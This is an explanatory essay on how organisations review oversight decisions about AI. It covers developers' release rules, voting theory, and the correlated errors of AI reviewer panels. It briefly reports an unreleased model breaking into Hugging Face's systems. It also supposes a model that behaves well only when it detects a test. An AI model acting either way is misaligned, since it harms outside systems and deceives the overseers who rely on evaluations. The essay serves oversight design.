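# How to review oversight decisions about AI: majority, weighted, consensus and adversarial procedures

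## Oversight decisions about AI and who reviews them today

An oversight decision determines what an AI system may do, or under what safeguards. Developers make these decisions when they release, restrict, stop or restart a model. Companies that use AI make them when they let agents (AI systems that act on a computer to complete a task) access their code or customers. A review procedure is the set of rules for who examines an oversight decision, in what order, and how their judgements are combined into one verdict. Reviewers are the people who give these judgements, and AI reviewers are AI models that do the same. Groups reviewed dangerous proposals long before AI, and most of the evidence on how well their procedures work comes from medicine, juries, scientific peer review and engineering.

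### Three decisions

The most familiar oversight decision is whether to release a model. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A few weeks later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level because, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and it needed stronger safeguards before release. A company can also choose a limited release, as Google did at the end of September when it kept its Gemini 4 Argon model from the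 general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Reviewers therefore judge a model together with its safeguards and its intended users.

A second decision, less visible and much more common, is whether an agent may change production code, the software that a company is running for its customers, without anyone checking. Companies commonly want a second person to review such changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and Anthropic included mandatory review of production code in the security plans reproduced in its policy's version history (Anthropic (2026)). Letting an agent work unsupervised removes the second reader from every future change, so by approving a single permission, reviewers may allow thousands of actions that nobody looks at. OpenAI's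 framework covers agents that work only inside the company, but mainly those that substantially advance the capability frontier. The company's senior safety reviewers would probably never see an ordinary coding agent, and whoever runs the code base would decide.

The third case is restarting a system after an incident. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists OpenAI's conditions for going ahead with the large run: smaller-scale training and tests of how the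 models behave, a check that the safeguards work, and "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models pursue what their developers intend. Someone has to judge when that evidence is enough, and that judgement is as much an oversight decision as the original approval was.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A wrong approval lets through a proposal that reviewers should have refused, and a wrong refusal blocks one they should have approved. The two error rates need to be kept separate because a total count of mistakes can mislead. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 proposals, 10 of them unsafe, and is right 80% of the time on safe and unsafe proposals alike. On average, this reviewer approves 2 unsafe proposals and refuses 18 safe ones, making 20 mistakes. A second reviewer who approves everything without reading it makes only 10 mistakes, but lets through all 10 unsafe proposals.

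Wrong approvals tend to become apparent, as with the Hugging Face breach, but wrong refusals mostly go unnoticed because nobody observes what the refused model would have done. Developers know that wrong refusals have downsides too. OpenAI argued in its August statement on Astra that models with strong hacking skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses while careless ones continue may leave the world less safe. These arguments have some force, but they are also convenient for a company that would like to release its product, which is a reason to have someone other than the product's sponsors weigh them.

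The rule for handling doubt partly settles the trade-off between wrong approvals and wrong refusals before any reviewer gives a judgement. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI explains that it has sometimes treated a model as past a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That rule lowers the risk of a wrong approval but leads to more wrong refusals, or at least to more delay and heavier safeguards than a model turns out to need.

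### Four procedures and four kinds of decision

Most review procedures that organisations use belong to one of four families. In a majority vote, each reviewer gives a judgement and the side with more than half the votes wins. A more general version sets an approval bar, the number of reviewers who must approve, which can be anywhere from one to all. In a weighted vote, some reviewers count for more than others, for instance because they have a better record on similar cases. In a consensus procedure, the reviewers discuss the proposal until enough of them agree. In adversarial review, either someone is assigned to argue against the proposal, whatever their own opinion of it, or two sides argue before a judge.

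Which of these suits a decision depends a good deal on the kind of decision. A routine decision resembles many earlier ones whose outcomes are known, and a mistake is easy to undo. Developers already treat some releases as routine. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model adapted from one below the danger thresholds ordinarily needs no new safety measures. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the standard example of an irreversible decision, because anyone can then copy them and remove the safeguards. A decision is without precedent when no earlier case is similar enough to judge it by. OpenAI defines its Critical level in similar terms, as a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". A previously failed decision is one that reviewers have approved before, in the same or nearly the same form, with a bad result.

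A decision can be of several kinds at once. OpenAI's suspended training run followed a failure and concerned abilities that the company had not handled before. If a model in training broke into outside systems again, some of the damage might be permanent. A decision's kind can also change over time. Permission for a coding agent may be routine for a year, then become a previously failed decision after its first serious outage. Routing means choosing which review procedure a decision goes to. Any organisation with more than one procedure does this, whether or not it has written rules.

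### OpenAI: a recommendation to the chief executive

The leading developers' published rules include almost no voting procedures. OpenAI's rules describe advisers in the most detail. They cover risks of severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Before a release that the framework covers, staff run automated tests on the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for deeper evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose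 stricter conditions.

The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The chair decides the group's view when necessary, so a divided group still sends leadership a single recommendation. The group must give its reasons, but the framework does not require it to record how many members disagreed, so a chief executive could receive the same recommendation from a united group as from an evenly divided one.

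The group also cannot block a release by delaying. The framework explicitly says it cannot "filibuster", and leadership may decide without it. The group makes the final decision on only a few preliminary matters, such as whether the framework applies to a doubtful case. This power matters because a model outside the framework gets none of this scrutiny, but it lets the group decide only what gets reviewed, not the outcome.

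The board of directors has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them or order a different course. A reversal corrects a wrong approval only if the act can still be undone. For example, the board could withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers, but not weights that strangers had already downloaded. There is also a fast track for sudden dangers, in which the group handles a report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. This speeds up the review, but the same person still makes the decision.

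The Astra case shows how little of this outsiders can observe. OpenAI attributed its conclusion of 7 August to test results and expert assessments, and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused only the activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. This may well be consistent with the rule, because OpenAI only suspected at that point that the model was Critical. But readers of the statement cannot tell who decided whether the narrower pause complied with the rule, or whether anyone objected.

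These rules are due to change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and its legal-compliance document refers readers to the framework for details of how the company decides on deployments. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement, and it does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 rules by early December 2026. The staffing behind the rules is also in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team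 in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains. This matters more than an ordinary reorganisation would, because an advisory group depends heavily on whoever prepares its evidence.

### Google DeepMind: an unnamed governance function

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs models from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gives far less detail on who decides. A model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels may be released outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, high-risk uses inside the company require the same finding.

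Google's framework is more specific about evidence. It has two tiers of danger, "tracked" levels for significant harm and "critical" levels for severe harm. At both tiers, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At the critical tier, they must add a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the model is safe enough for the proposed use. New versions of an existing model first go through a lighter check of whether their abilities have grown enough to need a full assessment. This is in effect a routing system that varies the amount of evidence required. An outsider cannot know whether it also varies the people who judge the evidence.

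The governance chapter is one short paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". A researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, objected in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the chapter leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The objection is fair, and without those details no one can tell from the chapter whether Google's procedure is stricter or looser than OpenAI's. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest on the company's list in July, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still assesses the model against the same two tiers.

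### Anthropic: two approvals, sometimes four

Anthropic also leaves the ordinary decision to executives, but it has a written rule that changes who must approve. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fifth version in under five months, so anyone relying on its terms should check the date.

The policy centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to describe the dangers of its models and its reasons for accepting them. Each report covers all the models open to the public at the time and some that only staff use. Internal experts write the draft, other staff look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the critics' comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out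 the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that depend on it may proceed. The comments then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can select members of the board. Objections at Anthropic therefore reach the people who decide, though they don't have to answer them, whereas the chair's summary at OpenAI may not record a minority view separately.

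The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. But they must both explicitly approve the report as well when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its own models add relatively little danger given the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. The decision then requires four approvals instead of two. Because an additional required approval can block a decision to go ahead but can't overturn a refusal, the rule helps prevent wrong approvals but also causes some wrong refusals.

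The trigger is sensible. In a race, a comparison with competitors can justify almost any release because some rival nearly always seems less careful, and executives under commercial pressure are badly placed to judge the comparison alone. The word "major" is a weakness, because the policy does not specify who determines how large a role the comparison played. The officers who would otherwise decide by themselves have an obvious interest in the answer.

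Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report when two conditions both hold. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whose contribution to research plausibly explains an observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The second condition is met if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust finds that it is. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have a close personal relationship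 with anyone there.

These reviewers publish a judgement but cannot veto a decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The decision can therefore come before their comments, and a reviewer may report a serious mistake only after the release. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

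Neither trigger depends on whether a decision can be undone or has gone wrong before. If Anthropic wanted to restart a system after an accident, and did not justify the restart by what competitors were doing, the policy would have the same two officers who approve an ordinary Risk Report make the decision.

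## Counting and weighting reviewers' votes

The usual argument for deciding by vote goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, and each member independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. Larger groups do worse if p is below one half, so the best panel then has one member.

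For an odd number of reviewers n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, adding up the terms for every m from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here m is the number of reviewers who judge correctly, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the n reviewers.

In a standard panel of five reviewers, each is right 80% of the time on safe and unsafe proposals alike. All five are right in 32.8% of cases, exactly four in 41.0% and exactly three in 20.5%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, 10 of them unsafe, the panel makes an average of 0.6 wrong approvals and 5.2 wrong refusals, compared with 2 and 18 for a single reviewer.

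Adding reviewers improves a panel's accuracy by changing the outcome of close votes. A panel of three is right 89.6% of the time, and two more reviewers can change its verdict only if the first three split two to one. They turn a wrong verdict into a right one in 6.1% of cases and do the reverse in 1.5%, which raises accuracy by 4.6 percentage points to 94.2%. Each further pair adds less, with seven reviewers right 96.7% of the time and nine right 98.0%.

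### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model can find security flaws without help and whether a safeguard stops it are questions of fact. How much risk to accept is largely a question of values, and a majority vote on it shows only what most reviewers prefer.

The reviewers must also be right more often than not on each kind of proposal separately. Suppose five reviewers recognise safe proposals easily but each catch only 40% of unsafe ones. A majority vote would catch 32%, fewer than a single reviewer would. Because most proposals are safe, these reviewers could still have an excellent overall record.

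Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that it is in tension with competence. Reviewers of the same proposal usually see the same evidence, so their votes are correlated. One can formally restore independence by holding the case and its evidence fixed, so that reviewers differ only in their individual mistakes. But when the evidence is misleading, most reviewers will probably be wrong, however competent they are on average. For example, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would mislead everyone who relies on the test results, and adding reviewers who see the same results would not help.

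### Five votes that count as two

Suppose that all five members of the standard panel share one judgement in 40% of cases, perhaps because they all trust the same test report, and judge independently in the rest. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time. In the shared cases the majority is only as accurate as a single reviewer, at 80%, while in the others it is right 94.2% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 94.2% = 88.5%.

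The panel now approves 11.5% of unsafe proposals, about twice as many as before. Adding reviewers can't make it as accurate as five independent reviewers, because even an unlimited number would be right in only 80% of the shared cases, and so in 92% of all cases. Shared judgements affect unanimous votes far more. Five independent reviewers would all approve an unsafe proposal about 0.03% of the time, while the panel with shared judgements does so 8% of the time.

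Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, φ (phi). Each reviewer has a list with a 1 for every case they got wrong and a 0 for every case they got right, and φ is the correlation between two reviewers' lists. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. In the example, φ is exactly 0.4 for every pair of reviewers.

The correlation determines how much random error remains when k votes go into an average. If one vote has variance σ², the average of k independent votes has variance σ²/k. With an average correlation of φ, the variance is σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k instead. The number of fully independent votes that would give the same variance is therefore

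effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The standard panel with φ = 0.4 has 5/2.6, or about 1.9, effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, points out that this number cannot exceed 1/φ. At φ = 0.4, the limit is 2.5 effective votes, however many reviewers an organisation adds.

### Kohli's nine AI reviewers

The example is close to what happens with real AI reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer.

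The average correlation of errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes out of nine. Kohli measured how often each model made each type of mistake at three levels of difficulty, then simulated votes in which the models made mistakes at the same rates but independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. Hard questions can't explain much of this gap because the simulation accounted for difficulty. Kohli attributes 6.8% of the gap to them, or 13.5% when using ten levels of difficulty.

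All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their verdicts were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those were right, compared with more than 99.9% under independence. A unanimous vote was therefore not near certainty, but it was still more reliable than a vote with any dissent, which was right only 63.1% of the time.

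Kohli repeated the test on two more collections of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where the models choose the better of two answers to a request.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine right | Best single model right | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
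| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For six of the nine models in the main test, removing that model alone made the majority more accurate. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Rewording the question made almost no difference.

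Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a defensible reading that most people didn't share. Ambiguity can't fully explain the result, though, because RewardBench has definite answers and produced the fewest effective votes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test didn't involve judging whether an AI system was safe. The exact figure of 2.18 probably won't carry over to a safety review, but there is little reason to expect independent votes there either.

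Kohli estimates that panels of people have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same sentence pairs. The estimate is rough because it comes from drawing ten answers at a time from the pooled responses, without following individual people. It also concerns members of the public working separately, and colleagues who share a briefing and an employer may well be less independent.

### Whether different models help

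Other panels of AI reviewers give similar figures. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) collected repeated votes from the same model. The errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for another, and going from one vote to five barely changed accuracy.

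A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, counted 2.6 effective votes among 21 combinations of models and instructions, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the correct minority lost the vote. In general, a majority is likely to beat its best member when the members are about equally good, and to lose when one is well ahead. An organisation can rely on the best member instead only if it knows in advance which one it is.

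Using models from different developers reduces the correlation between reviewers, but less than one would hope. In *SynthAVE* the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.047, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different families. Using more accurate models may make the problem worse, since Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that such models agree more on their wrong answers.

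Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation can achieve so little. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

e₁e₂ + φ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

For two members of the standard panel with φ = 0.4, the chance that both are wrong is 4% + 6.4% = 10.4%. Lowering φ to 0.3 reduces it to 8.8%. Keeping φ at 0.4 but making each reviewer right 85% of the time reduces it to 7.4%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share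 rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A difference in model family is therefore a poor reason to choose a less accurate reviewer.

The average correlation also doesn't measure how often every reviewer fails at once, which matters a great deal for safety because no vote, weighted or not, can be right when every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two panels can have identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail together. Chen's 67 models, which included leading models of mid-2026, all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations implied. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the ratio is uncertain. Counting the past cases that every reviewer got wrong is still a simple and useful addition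 to computing φ.

### Making votes more independent

Reviewers make different mistakes when they have different information and use different methods. If a coding agent asks for permission to change production code unsupervised, five reviewers could all read the same summary of its test results. Alternatively, one could read the summary, a second could read a sample of the agent's past changes line by line, a third could try to make it cause damage in a copy of the system, a fourth could study outages that similar agents have caused, and a fifth could check whether engineers can reverse its changes. A misleading summary would then deceive only one reviewer. None of the studies above tested such a division of work on oversight decisions, so the case for it rests mainly on the arithmetic. A reviewer who sees only part of the evidence may also be less accurate alone.

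The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could all make the same error because they judge the same staff reports. Even if their backgrounds vary, they can't see a danger that the tests didn't cover.

Reviewers should also record their judgements before any discussion. Suppose each of the other four members of the standard panel adopts the most senior reviewer's view half of the time and judges independently otherwise. When the senior reviewer is wrong, each of the others is right only 40% of the time, so the majority is seldom right. The majority's overall accuracy drops from 94.2% to 83.3%, hardly better than the senior reviewer alone. Recording judgements first prevents this and gives the organisation data it can later use to calculate φ.

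An organisation can detect some of the errors its AI reviewers share, even when it doesn't know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If two models both accept "this number is larger" and "this number is smaller", they must share an error. An organisation could similarly ask its reviewers whether a code change is safe and, in a separate session, whether it is unsafe. The check gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one pass it just as two correct models would.

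### Giving better reviewers more weight

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate. If their accuracy differs and their errors are independent, an exact rule for weighting their votes follows from Bayes' rule in a few steps. Shapley and Grofman (1984) gave an early statement of the weighting rule in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

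Suppose a proposal is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a reviewer who is right with probability p approves it. That approval occurs with probability p if the proposal is safe and 1 − p if it is unsafe, so it multiplies the odds of safety by p/(1 − p). A refusal divides the odds by the same number. When errors are independent, the factors of all the reviewers multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each reviewer's vote then has the weight

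w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of being right. The panel approves if the weights of those in favour add up to more than the weights of those against.

A reviewer who is right half of the time gets a weight of 0, since such a vote is no better than a coin toss. At 60% the weight is 0.41, at 80% it is 1.39 and at 90% it is 2.20. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, meaning that the panel should count the vote for the opposite side. (Few organisations would do that to a colleague, but it can make sense for a sensor or a badly designed automatic check.)

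The weights grow faster with accuracy than most people would guess. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and should prevail against five reviewers who are each right 60% of the time, whose combined weight is 2.03. The odds in favour of the lone reviewer are only 9 to 7.6, and a sixth such opponent would reverse the verdict. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with a larger effect, in which three experts are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, but with the best weights the 90% expert outvotes the other four and the group is right 90% of the time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that equal votes are the best possible rule in the standard panel, where everyone is equally accurate, still assuming independence.

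The derivation assumed even odds that a proposal is safe. If 90 of every 100 proposals are safe, the starting odds are 9 to 1, which adds 2.20 in favor of approval, as much as one more vote from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. If a wrong approval is nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal, that subtracts 2.20. Prior odds and the relative harm of the two errors therefore change the vote total a proposal needs for approval, but not the reviewers' weights.

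Each reviewer may need two weights, one for approvals and one for refusals. Suppose a cautious reviewer refuses 95% of unsafe proposals but approves only 60% of safe ones. An approval from this reviewer is strong evidence that a proposal is safe, with a weight of ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. A refusal is weaker evidence that it is unsafe, with a weight of ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.87. A single weight would ignore the difference between the reviewer's rates of wrong approvals (5%) and wrong refusals (40%).

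### Where the weights come from

The most direct way to weight votes is to score reviewers on past cases with known outcomes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gives a reviewer with c correct judgements out of n the weight ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). The added ones keep short records from producing extreme weights. Without them, a newcomer who had been right three times out of three would receive infinite weight. With them, a reviewer with no record gets 0, one who was right nine times out of ten gets 1.61, and one who was right 90 times out of 100 gets 2.11, closer to the 2.20 that 90% accuracy would give without the added ones.

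Li tested several voting rules on two collections of paired answers. On the first, with 38 AI reviewers, a simple majority was right 70.4% of the time, and log-odds weights raised this to 73.9%. On the second, with 104 reviewers, the weights raised accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6%. Keeping only the three reviewers with the best records and weighting their votes raised accuracy further, to 80.3% and 95.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from identifying weak reviewers.

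The weighted totals were also badly overconfident when Li read them as probabilities, as one would expect if they count every repetition of a shared error as new evidence. Li reports that a correction fitted to labelled cases almost eliminated the problem. But for the losses reported on the first collection to be so small, the corrected panel would have to be right on more than 97% of the pairs. Rescaling the totals could hardly achieve that unless nearly all the pairs had the same correct answer, so I doubt the size of this improvement.

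 Its finding about raw totals doesn't depend on that correction.

Past cases in oversight are also limited as a basis for weights because an organisation learns how a proposal turned out only if it approved it. Reviewers whose caution usually prevails therefore get little credit for the dangers they averted and little blame for needless refusals. Test cases with known answers can supply some of the missing evidence. Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes setting weights from a short test on the subject and limiting how much any one person can count, though a shorter test makes the weights depend more on luck.

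The panel can also weight votes by the reviewers' own confidence. If a reviewer says a proposal is 90% likely to be safe, the panel can add ln(0.9/0.1) to the tally in favor, and a smaller amount when the same reviewer is less sure. This works only if stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time when claiming 99% confidence would get a weight of 4.60 instead of 1.39.

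The third source, agreement, does not require known outcomes. Suppose reviewers A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their errors are independent and each is right more often than not, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method of this kind in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer to each case, such as the majority verdict, and uses those answers to estimate each reviewer's error rates for each type of case. It then uses the error rates to revise the answers, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

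Ai and colleagues estimated weights from agreement among four AI models, without using any labelled cases. Weighting improved slightly on a simple majority in each of three tests, from 72.2% to 73.7%, from 89.3% to 90.4% and from 85.2% to 85.8%.

The method can fail badly when reviewers share errors. Suppose B and C are copies of one model, each right 70% of the time, and A is an independent reviewer who is right 90% of the time. B and C always agree, and A agrees with each of them on 66% of cases. The same calculation estimates that B and C are right 100% of the time and A only 66%. In Kohli's main test, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

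Reviewers' weights can also change as outcomes become known. In the weighted majority algorithm, which the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, all reviewers start with equal weight. Whenever the panel's verdict proves wrong, everyone who voted for it loses a fixed share of their weight, such as half. This guarantees a limit on the panel's mistakes, even if reviewers share errors. If the best of five reviewers makes ten mistakes over some period, a panel that halves weights makes fewer than 30. That limit is loose, and the panel has to make mistakes to learn, which is tolerable for small code changes but unacceptable for releasing model weights.

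### When equal votes are better

The most common reason to leave votes equal is that reviewers' records are short. Suppose all five members of the standard panel are right 80% of the time, but the organisation has only ten past cases for each. Each reviewer has an 11% chance of a perfect score, so 43% of panels will have at least one member with a perfect score. If one reviewer scores ten out of ten and the other four score eight, Li's formula gives the lucky reviewer a weight of 2.40 and the others 1.10 each. The lucky reviewer and any one other can then outvote the remaining three. The panel's accuracy falls from 94.2% to 88.1%, about as much as it lost through shared judgements in 40% of cases. Telling an 80% reviewer from a 90% reviewer with reasonable confidence takes roughly 100 cases each, and few organisations have made 100 comparable release decisions.

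Rough weights are good enough when reviewers differ greatly in skill, because a weight matters only if it changes which groups of reviewers can win a vote. In Abramowitz and colleagues' example with the 90% expert, a chair who was quite poor at judging the experts still chose weights that made the group right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under ideal weights. They also cite work showing that a simple majority comes close to the best rule for some typical mixtures of skill, as long as every reviewer is right more often than not. Excluding people or models that are no better than chance is therefore more urgent than fine-tuning the weights of the rest.

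Even a reviewer's long record can be useless when the task changes. Yang and colleagues compared AI reviewers on four collections of judgements and found that no model came first on all of them, and that newer versions weren't reliably better than the ones they replaced. A reviewer's weight for routine code changes is little guide to how well that reviewer judges biological risks, and an AI reviewer should start a new record after an update.

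Shared errors undermine the weights because the log-odds rule adds up votes as if each were separate evidence. Three near-copies of a model that is right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 4.16 and outvote an independent reviewer who is right 90% of the time, although together they provide little more evidence than one of them, whose weight is 1.39. Kohli tested whether better aggregation could recover the accuracy lost to correlation. Weighting the nine models by their accuracy, which Kohli measured against the correct answers, raised the main result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across all four tasks, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority and the independent prediction. Weights that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate than a simple majority on another task.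 An organisation whose panel includes near-copies would do better to give them one vote between them and offer the freed seats to reviewers who examine something else.

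## Setting how many approvals are needed

Besides weighting votes, an organisation has to decide how many approvals a proposal needs. On a panel of five reviewers, a majority is three. Requiring more approvals makes every proposal harder to pass, including safe ones. The table gives the results for the standard panel, assuming that its members err independently and that 10 of every 100 proposals are unsafe.

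| Approvals needed | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Wrong approvals per 100 proposals | Wrong refusals per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 99.97% | 6.7 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 99.3% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 0.58 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.67% | 73.7% | 0.07 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 32.8% | 0.003 | 60.5 |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrong approvals, but the panel then refuses two thirds of the safe proposals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a wrong approval does than a wrong refusal.

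### When to raise the bar

Requiring four approvals instead of three changes the outcome only for proposals that get exactly three approvals. This happens to 20.48% of safe proposals and 5.12% of unsafe ones. Per 100 proposals, the panel refuses another 18.43 safe ones to stop another 0.512 unsafe ones, or 36 safe proposals for each unsafe one. Four approvals are therefore better than three if a wrong approval is more than 36 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Going from four to five means refusing 36.86 more safe proposals to stop 0.064 more unsafe ones, so unanimity is better than four approvals only if a wrong approval is more than 576 times as bad. By the same calculation, a simple majority is the best rule when a wrong approval is between 2.25 and 36 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

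The odds from the previous section give the same numbers more quickly. The odds that a proposal is safe start at 9 to 1. Each approval multiplies them by 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. Three approvals and two refusals give odds of 36 to 1, while four approvals and one refusal give 576 to 1. The panel should refuse the proposal whenever the cost ratio is higher than the odds.

Few people could say whether a wrong approval is 30 or 40 times as bad as a wrong refusal, but a rough estimate is often enough because the switching points are a factor of 16 apart. A code change that engineers can undo in minutes may well need only a simple majority. A release that could contribute to thousands of deaths probably calls for unanimity, if the panel should approve it at all.

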